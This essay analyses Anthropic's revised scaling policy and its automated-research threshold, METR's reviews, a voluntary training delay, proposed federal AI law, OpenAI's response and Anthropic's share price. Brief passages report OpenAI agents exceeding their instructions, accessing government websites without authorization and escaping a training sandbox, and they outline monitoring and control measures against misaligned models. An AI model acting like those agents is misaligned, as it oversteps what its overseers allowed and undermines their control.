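The old promise to pause was also weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post acknowledges that Anthropic was to blame for making people think it had bound itself to pause. Still, Anthropic had to publish a new policy to drop the promise, so outsiders at least learned that it was gone.

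The rewrite came as Anthropic's models were nearing one of the old thresholds. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, but that ruling out a crossing with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to show how it was controlling the risks from misaligned models. Anthropic was already writing such reports voluntarily, so crossing the lower threshold would probably not have forced a pause, though crossing the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, might have.

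Anthropic replaced the promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain what dangers Anthropic's models pose and whether the company thinks the benefits justify them.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

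The current policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in positions where they could do lasting sabotage, and one concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the research threshold, and the policy's strictest rules on delay apply only to these models.

There are two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The other is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate. In that case, it must also be plausible that automated research causes much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still faster progress. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one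 it would otherwise have expected, and with the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, which squares the yearly gain because improvements multiply. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, or nine times the "effective" scale. At double the rate, a year would bring 81 times the effective scale. At 1.9 times the normal rate, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, it would bring about 65 times.

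Anthropic notes that researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily double the rate of progress. In Cotra's simplest model, if computing power stays the same, doubling labour raises the rate by only 41%, and researchers would have to get four times as much done to double it.

Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI tools restored it. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before, so Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold under version 3.4. The company reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold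 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The August report and METR's review

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported on August 14 that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. According to Benzinga's summary of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

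METR, which also read a private version, thought this was an understatement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private reports. In the public report, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested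 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about the wording. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 means a yearly gain of about 76 times instead of 81, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. A reader of the public report would have concluded that Anthropic was below the threshold, when the company privately thought it might have exceeded it. The omission probably didn't hide a serious danger, since METR agreed that the risk was low.

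METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had found other weaknesses in Anthropic's February report. It criticized the company's use of a staff survey, because respondents to such surveys find it hard to give well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which was the possibility that mattered by November.

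Anthropic changed its public position five days after METR's review. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold and that this conclusion was based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. In effect, Anthropic did not concede METR's point about July.

The policy counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one, which makes the distinction less important, and it already had that rule when Anthropic wrote the August report. If the company thought then that it might already have doubled its pace, and models were still improving, it would have had trouble arguing that it didn't expect a doubling soon. The answer depends partly on whether the factor in the report measured the same thing as the threshold, which only people who have read the private version can settle.

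### What Anthropic must do after crossing it

Crossing the research threshold doesn't automatically stop any training. The policy lists several things that Anthropic "will" do at this point:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, a state it calls "eyes on everything";
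- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings;
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish Risk Reports on all this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

According to a footnote, this list of apparently firm duties only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. Several come from the Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic can change.

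The recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states won't gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security near RAND's fourth level. The developer should also be able to stop malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, and to show that its models have no dangerous goals. If Anthropic had bound itself to these standards, a six-week delay would probably have been too short to meet them.

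An appendix to the policy contains the only specific duties to delay. They depend on what competitors are doing.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Did it apply in November? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Very unlikely |
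| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' precautions, and delay as needed until it does | Very unlikely |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Possibly |

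The rule for a company in the lead comes closest to applying. Anthropic had just announced that it expected future models to bring it over the threshold, and the model it was about to pretrain could well be one of them. But for the rule to apply, the company also needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is close to saying that a competitor would. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead", so Anthropic could have argued that a three-month lead was enough, but nothing in the reported passages of the essay suggests that it did.

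The rule about careful competitors didn't require the delay either, but for a different reason. After OpenAI's incidents in July and September, Anthropic could hardly have had strong evidence that every close rival had contained the risk.

Under both rules, Anthropic has the strongest duty to delay when it is far ahead or when every developer close to it is already careful. It has no specific duty to delay in a close race between developers with doubtful safeguards, where a delay might be most needed. This follows from the policy's argument against pausing while others continue.

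### Was the delay inside the policy or outside it?

The timing is some evidence that the policy required the delay. Pretraining was to begin in November. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, and by November 19 it had disclosed a delay to a frontier run in its prospectus. But Amodei gave no date for the decision. If the run was due in the first days of November, Anthropic may have postponed it before making the declaration. Even if the declaration came first, it could have prompted the delay without the policy requiring one.

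Amodei's wording clearly suggests that the policy did not require the delay. He calls the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral". Ortutay reports his explanation that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, which would be a strange way to describe meeting an existing one. The condition for resuming also differs from the one in the appendix. Under the appendix's rule for the leader, a delay would end once Anthropic could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk, or once it lost its lead. Amodei wrote only that the company had to be satisfied with its progress.

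The delay is better described as a voluntary step towards the policy's goals. Since version 3.1, in April, Anthropic has stated explicitly that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the RSP doesn't require it. In the current version, the company adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases that the appendix doesn't cover. The work during the delay also resembles the plan for the research threshold. Restricted clusters improve security against theft, wider monitoring moves towards "eyes on everything", and checking new algorithms is part of assessing alignment.

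But the resemblance doesn't prove that the policy inspired the delay. Any developer worried about theft and misalignment would probably choose similar work.

The delay can also be seen as separate from the RSP. Amodei presents it as a first step towards following the legislation he wants, and the RSP contains no speed limit, no waiting period after training and no schedule for starting large runs. Anthropic had also given investors little hint of the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow frontier development on its own. A month later, Anthropic chose to slow its own development, at least for one run.

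The 14-day wait before a new model helps with capability research seems to fall outside the RSP. The pretraining delay is different because Anthropic explicitly reserved the right to hold back training, and used that right for purposes the RSP already names. The RSP therefore did not require the delay, but allowed it and probably favoured it, although the policy's argument about competitors counts against it.

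Amodei's legislative proposal would bring back much of what the 2023 policy promised, but would bind every frontier company. Ortutay quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February. His position is consistent if he thinks such a rule works only when rivals have to obey it too. On that reading, the delay looks like a limited trial of a rule that Anthropic will no longer promise to follow alone.

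### Who can end a voluntary delay?

Anthropic's management can end the delay at any time. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy doesn't require them to ask the board before starting a training run, announce the start, or explain what improved during the delay.

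Employees can report breaches of the RSP anonymously, and Anthropic must commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. These measures also do little to enforce the delay, because starting the run early would not breach the policy.

Outsiders should learn something from the next Risk Report, because Anthropic has to describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards, acknowledge any Roadmap goals it missed and disclose where it has removed information from the public version. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. The last report came out by mid-August, so the next is due by mid-February, which could be several weeks after pretraining starts. The report only has to cover models that Anthropic has released or uses internally, so the company could leave out a model still in pretraining.

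Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. This deadline probably doesn't apply to the November 10 statement, because Anthropic based it on future models. If the statement had been about a model in internal use that posed such risks, the analysis would be due by December 10.

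The same ambiguity affects outside review. Anthropic must get a full external review when a report that covers a highly capable model is heavily redacted. The reviewers receive an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. If Anthropic expects to cross the threshold but concludes that no existing model has done so, it could argue that the requirement hasn't yet taken effect. That would be a poor way to treat a threshold METR regards as an early warning.

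The Long-Term Benefit Trust could close this gap. Anthropic set up the trust to protect the company's public purpose, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. Since April the trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the trustees had not requested a review by the time of the August report. Anthropic must also brief them regularly on model training, so they should know more about the delay than the public.

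The trustees' main power is choosing directors. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Directors could intervene if they thought management was about to resume training recklessly. Trustees could replace directors who refused to do so, though that would be a drastic response to a dispute over a few weeks.

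Amodei and his six co-founders also have a great deal of power. A company they control holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders would therefore find it hard to force an early end to the delay. Anthropic's legal form also protects the decision, because a public benefit corporation must weigh its public purpose and the people it affects alongside shareholders' profits.

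The board and the trust must both approve any Risk Report in which comparisons with Anthropic's rivals play a major role. This would apply if the company resumed in January and later defended the decision in a Risk Report by relying heavily on the argument that its models added little to the danger other developers were already creating. Under the present timetable, the two bodies might not vote until the run was already under way.

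## What did Amodei ask of rivals and lawmakers, and how did they respond?

Anthropic's delay would matter much more if rivals copied it or lawmakers required something similar. Amodei tries to achieve both in his essay, which outlines a federal law and presents Anthropic's own measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles".

### How could one company's delay spread?

Amodei relies on a process he calls the Race to the Top, which means showing that a responsible practice can work, then letting "market-like forces" push other companies towards it. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand because they often work without anyone organizing them, which he thinks is why people underestimate them. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

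Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. If ten researchers turn down a rival and say they preferred a company willing to hold back a risky training run, the rival's managers know that their own policy is losing them staff. He writes that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. For example, a bank might prefer to buy from the more careful developer, or reporters might ask a company why it hasn't taken the same precaution as its competitor. Other companies can also adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

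All this probably works best for practices that burden a company little, such as letting evaluators into the building, which Altman promised to do on the day Amodei proposed it. A delay sets a company back in a close race, most of all if nobody else delays. A rival that wants to win back those ten researchers has easier options, such as hiring more alignment staff or publishing more of its safety work. Customers may even discourage a delay, since many of them want the most capable model they can get.

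Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates may praise one of Anthropic's practices to seem a good fit, even if it had little to do with their choice of employer. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, but a rival that noticed the exaggeration would have less reason to copy something as expensive as a delay.

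Amodei admits "a real tension" between leading the field and speeding it up. He writes that Anthropic has handled this imperfectly for six years and has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. A delay takes some pressure off rivals and gives them less reason to imitate Anthropic. Both effects are probably small for a six-week delay. They would grow if Anthropic delayed every generation of models, and the company might then have to choose between caution and influence.

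In September, Amodei wrote that the industry must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also made a more specific request, which the November essay restates, "that companies institute embedded evaluators with employee-like access". A rival could agree to evaluators without slowing down, and Amodei wants a law to bring about the slowdown itself.

### Five principles for a federal law

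The first principle would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, Constantin reports. Anthropic has long supported such requirements for models on sale, and California has already put some into law. The new proposal would apply much earlier, so Anthropic would have to assess its next model before pretraining begins in January. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy lets it leave a model still in pretraining out of its Risk Reports.

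The second is testing and auditing by government agencies or third parties, so that the public doesn't have to rely on a company's assessment of itself. The third would embed evaluators in every frontier company, as Anthropic has begun to do voluntarily. Embedded evaluators can notice what happens between periodic audits.

These three principles would help outsiders find out what a company is doing, and the remaining two would restrain it. The fourth, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, includes the 60- to 90-day wait before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. The fifth, pacing the frontier, would let the authorities block a model whose safeguards had fallen behind its capabilities.

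The 90-day wait and the pacing rule can lead to different results. A company with poor safeguards could wait 90 days and continue, so only the pacing rule would stop it. A company with excellent safeguards would pass the pacing test but would still have to wait before using its new model to build another.

### Limits on computing power or on unsafe models?

A simpler way to slow frontier AI development is to limit how much computing power a company may use to train one model. This is fairly easy to measure. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days, the run uses about 3 × 10^26 operations. An inspector can check this from the number of chips and their running time, without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

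A fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable models each year, because training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example of normal progress in Anthropic's policy, a model trained at the limit a year from now would perform like one trained today with three times the computing power. After two years, it would be nine times. To hold capability steady, lawmakers would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and they would need to know how fast methods were improving, which companies keep secret. The limit would also do little about the recent acceleration, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it.

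Amodei's pacing rule is based on a developer's safeguards, whereas a fixed limit on computing power restricts careful and careless developers equally. Under his rule, a developer can earn the right to continue by improving its safeguards, which gives it a reason to do the work that the extra time is for.

His rule also goes further than his June proposal, because it would let the authorities block training as well as deployment.

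The drawback of a rule based on safeguards is that somebody has to judge whether they are good enough. Before training, they would have to judge this for a model that doesn't exist yet. Scaling laws predict a model's error quite well but not its dangerous skills, so a company that wanted to proceed could always argue for a forecast of lower risk. A law could combine the two approaches, using computing power to decide which runs need a review and the state of the safeguards to decide which may go ahead. That would exempt most small developers from review, although a very efficient one might train a powerful model without reaching the computing threshold.

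### State laws, liability and China

Amodei opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own rules. Lotz quotes his view that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also fought an attempt in 2025 to block state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

Companies have a reasonable case for preemption, since complying with one law is easier than complying with 50. But AI is changing so fast that a federal law could be outdated within a year, and a state may be able to respond sooner than Congress. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about frontier models, and would let federal law override state law on more ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

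Amodei also wants to preserve tort liability, which lets people sue a company that harms them by failing to take reasonable care. He thinks complying with the new law shouldn't protect a company from such suits. Otherwise, a developer that knew of a danger the law had missed could ignore it without risking a lawsuit. But he doesn't think liability is enough on its own, partly because a court can't collect more than a company has. The threat of damages is therefore a weak deterrent when the possible harm is much larger than the company's assets.

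Amodei supports both precautions at home and restrictions on Chinese developers. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he backs three chip bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). A larger lead gives American companies more time to work on safety without falling behind.

According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei wrote on X on December 6 that the US industry should not pause by itself. He would support a global, verifiable pause that included China, but thought the chances of one were "very low". He considered a general slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would adopt controls that also constrained China, and China would limit its own development because AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

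Anthropic had taken much the same position in June, when it suggested a global pause. It warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would get ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) adds that Anthropic wanted companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop together under rules that everyone could verify. The November delay doesn't contradict this, provided it stays short. Amodei seems to think that an American company can pause alone for six weeks without falling too far behind, but not for a year or two. He hasn't said how long would be too long.

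China's government answered his December post without accepting or rejecting a pause. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework based on broad consensus, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports that Chinese state media had described the slowdown proposed in his September essay as an American strategy of containment. That reading is easy to reach because Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety while supporting measures meant to keep it behind. Both policies may be sensible, but if China's government believes his real aim is to keep it behind, it has little reason to cooperate on safety.

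### OpenAI's statement

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, later on November 30. It begins from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment", which they give as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that gives up human control. They want every frontier company to make the same commitment.

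*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. The first is a ceiling on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The ceiling would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second would require a developer to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

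The second principle is very close to Amodei's pacing rule. The ceiling differs from his speed limit because it restricts how capable a model may be rather than how quickly developers get there. A ceiling doesn't affect a company until its models approach it, when it may stop development completely, whereas a speed limit slows every generation but never stops development. In their essays, OpenAI proposes that the companies agree on shared limits, while Amodei asks Congress to impose them.

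OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", to show how close a model is to a limit. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average prediction error. A model with a perplexity of two is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If the error falls from 1.80 to 1.75, perplexity falls from about 6.0 to 5.8.

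A perplexity limit has an advantage as a rule about training: developers can forecast a large run's error from small ones, so they could estimate beforehand whether the model would cross the threshold. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at difficult tasks without making it any better at predicting text. Since progress increasingly comes from post-training, the limit could miss a lot of it. Comparing different companies' models is also tricky, because they split text into pieces of different lengths, and longer pieces are harder to predict. The companies would have to score their models per character, on the same text, and make sure that none of the models had seen it in training.

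Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say in their essay where the first limit should be set, who would check that companies respect it, or what the penalty for breaking it would be. Amodei's five principles are clearer about enforcement, at least in outline.

### How OpenAI's September pause compares

Altman and Brockman also mentioned OpenAI's September pause, which was already public. Beaumont (2026) had reported on September 28, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the pause began the week before. The pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization.

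| | OpenAI's pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| What it held up | Training and testing of the most capable models | The start of pretraining for the next frontier model |
| Cause | An agent escaped from a training sandbox | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it, according to Amodei |
| Start | Week of September 21 | November, exact date unknown |
| Length | Unclear; at most about ten weeks if it was over by November 30 | At least six weeks |
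| Condition for resuming | Confidence in "additional safeguards" | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security |

OpenAI's pause was probably more disruptive week for week, because it interrupted work already under way, while Anthropic held back at the point where waiting is least disruptive. But OpenAI could hardly have carried on as normal after an agent escaped, so Anthropic's decision is better evidence of what a company will do without an emergency, if Amodei's account of the motive is right.

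Anthropic has given more detail about what it did with the time, including how many staff it moved and how many security issues it fixed, while OpenAI has been more specific about what went wrong. When OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that same month, Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. Neither company named a test that its models or defences had to pass before training could go on.

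The dates also matter for judging Amodei's Race to the Top theory. OpenAI paused two months before Anthropic announced its delay, so it can't have been copying Anthropic. OpenAI had also used the word "pacing" before Amodei's September essay, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. That paper, from August 18, describes stronger safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that OpenAI's coming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. The November essay from Altman and Brockman appeared within hours of Amodei's and developed an idea that Pachocki had already published, so it probably wasn't a reaction to the delay either. The influence may well run in both directions. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators is still much better evidence for Amodei's theory, since Altman made it on the day Amodei asked for them.

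### Google, SpaceXAI and the problem of comparing promises

Other AI leaders had supported a slowdown in principle before Anthropic's delay. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, responded favourably to the September essay. Google's leaders backed a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

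In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models from across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed it (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). Such a body would serve much the same purpose as Amodei's second principle. Yet the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for Gemini's leap. Google can consistently want common tests and keep using AI to improve its models until those tests are in place, but a company that intended to slow down only when everybody else had to would behave the same way.

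Such endorsements are easy to make, and they show support for a coordinated slowdown but not a willingness to act first. They also give no assurance that developers outside the group of American companies that hire from one another would slow down. A Chinese company doesn't lose many recruits to Anthropic, so competition for talent, the main force behind the Race to the Top, puts little pressure on it.

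Even companies that want to keep the same standard may find it hard to tell whether the others are keeping it. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish figures on how fast their models are improving, but they disagree about the unit of measurement and about when to slow down, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026). The choice of unit could easily decide whether a rule applies. Some of METR's analyses put Anthropic's speed-up above twofold and others below, so a rule that took effect when the pace of progress doubled might or might not bind the company. Two companies could each honestly keep their own promise while one developed models much faster than the other.

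Secrecy about training runs and unreleased models makes this worse. If each of five companies had an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five did would be 59%. Each company would know this when deciding whether to comply. Embedded evaluators could help a lot, but only if they worked at every company, used the same definitions and could report a breach at one company to the others.

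### Could a slowdown break antitrust law?

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

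Both had a point. American antitrust law generally lets a company hold back its own product for its own reasons, even if it knows a rival is doing the same. An agreement between them is much more likely to break the law. Anthropic could therefore delay its training run without a waiver, and Amodei's description of its actions as "voluntary and unilateral" is also the safest one legally. A waiver would help most with an agreement on common limits, which OpenAI's essay calls for.

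A company would find it easier to wait if it knew that its rivals would wait too, but any exchange of assurances makes the delay look more like an agreement. Irving's proposal, in which a company resumes training if nobody joins its pause, could raise this problem if companies discussed it in private. A law avoids the problem because companies that obey the same rule haven't agreed to anything among themselves. They are also generally free to lobby for the law together.

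A law would also answer a political objection. Karpf argued in September that the AI industry shouldn't police itself, and that Amodei was a poor choice to set the pace because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection, since they would give much of the testing and the power to block a model to others.

### Congress and the White House

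President Trump's best-known remarks on slowing AI date from September, so they concern Amodei's first essay, not the delay. On September 13 he acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Within days he called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helped China, Hsiao reports. European governments also gave the idea little support, saying that halting AI was not an option.

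The White House later moved partway towards Amodei's position on oversight, with its Accord on Super Intelligence and the incident hotline with China, but neither requires companies to train their models more slowly. Trump could accept the first three of Amodei's principles and still reject the last two, the ones that would directly restrain development.

Trump's view matters because he can veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override him. In September, Congress was far from that majority. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus while Trump remained opposed to regulation.

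One Senate draft from that month came close to part of what Amodei wants. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws. If a similar bill returns, Amodei may have to choose between his pacing rule and his opposition to overriding state laws. His phrase "most areas" leaves him some room to compromise, for instance by letting federal law override state law only where the two cover exactly the same risk.

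The prospects improved somewhat in the autumn. AI was a major issue in the midterm elections, and the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Members of Congress were already previewing their AI plans in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, told the magazine that there seemed to be bipartisan support for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and incident reports. Such requirements would cover much of Amodei's first two principles. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further than Amodei by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence.

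Newsweek also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. Public support for guardrails helps Amodei's proposals, but the distrust of AI leaders suggests that lawmakers might find them easier to sell if they came from someone else.

Anthropic will almost certainly start training the delayed model before any such law could stop it. The company hopes to begin pretraining in January, the same month the new Congress convenes. Even an unusually fast bill would have to pass both chambers, and regulators would then need time to write the thresholds and hire people who could apply them.

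## How did investors react?

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, and kept rising for the next three days. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and other important news about the company came out at the same time. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, though they weren't alarmed by it.

### From the share offering to the announcement

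Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81 billion, Ortutay reports. When public trading began on November 19, the first trades were about 34% above the offer price, or roughly $111, according to EconoTimes. The gain had shrunk to 17% by the close, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

The share price then dropped 6.5% on November 24, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026), a bulletin from a Chinese business newspaper. That week it touched $73.85, 11% below the offer price, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

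Other technology shares were falling too. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 3.8% and the S&P 500 lost 3.1% in November, the worst November for both since the 2008 financial crisis. The article cites doubts about whether AI investment will pay off, uncertainty over Nvidia's management, and the chance of higher interest rates, none of which had much to do with Anthropic's safety policy.

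Anthropic's shares began recovering before Amodei's essay. They rose on November 25, then gained more than 10% on November 27 to close at $91.88. More than half of the climb from $73.85 to the November 30 close came before the delay was public.

### The price from November 30 to December 4

The shares jumped roughly 7% when the market opened on November 30, according to Nolan. The first trade was at $96.63, a gain of about 5%, and by early afternoon the price had reached $102.32, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026). They closed at $106.45, a record close but still below the first trades on November 19.

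| Date | Anthropic's shares | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| November 27 | $91.88 at the close, up more than 10% | Short session after Thanksgiving |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close, up 15.9% | Nasdaq up 1.45%, Philadelphia chip index up 2.7% |
| December 1 | Record close | Dow Jones index up for a seventh day |
| December 2 | About $112 at the close | Dow Jones index down |
| December 3 | About $121 at the close, up 8.3% | Main US indexes mixed |
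| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44, down 5.5% | Philadelphia chip index down 6% during the morning |

Anthropic did far better than the market on November 30. Nvidia rose only 1.4% and the chipmaker Broadcom 3.8%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 7.4%, but some of that may have reflected Anthropic's gain, because Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

Investors traded 335.5 million Anthropic shares that day, about a third of the number sold in the offering. 정 notes that this was 2.3 times the volume of the previous session, but that session fell on the day after Thanksgiving, when US markets close three hours early. Volume per hour of trading rose by only about a quarter.

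每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at a record high on December 3. That close was a little over 45% above the offer price. The next morning the shares reached $124.17 and then lost 7.8% within minutes, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Chip shares were also dropping sharply at the time. The Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), about 1% below its November 30 close. So Anthropic's gains that week were not part of a general recovery in technology shares.

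### Would an event study credit the delay?

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share with an event study. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, often from 100 or more earlier trading days. The expected return on the day of the news is R = α + βM, where M is the market's return, β is how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat. They subtract the expected return from the actual return to get the abnormal return, then compare it with the share's ordinary daily variation.

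The market's rise explains little of Anthropic's gain on November 30. Assuming α is zero, the abnormal return is 14.4% if Anthropic moves one for one with the Nasdaq, and 13% if it moves twice as much.

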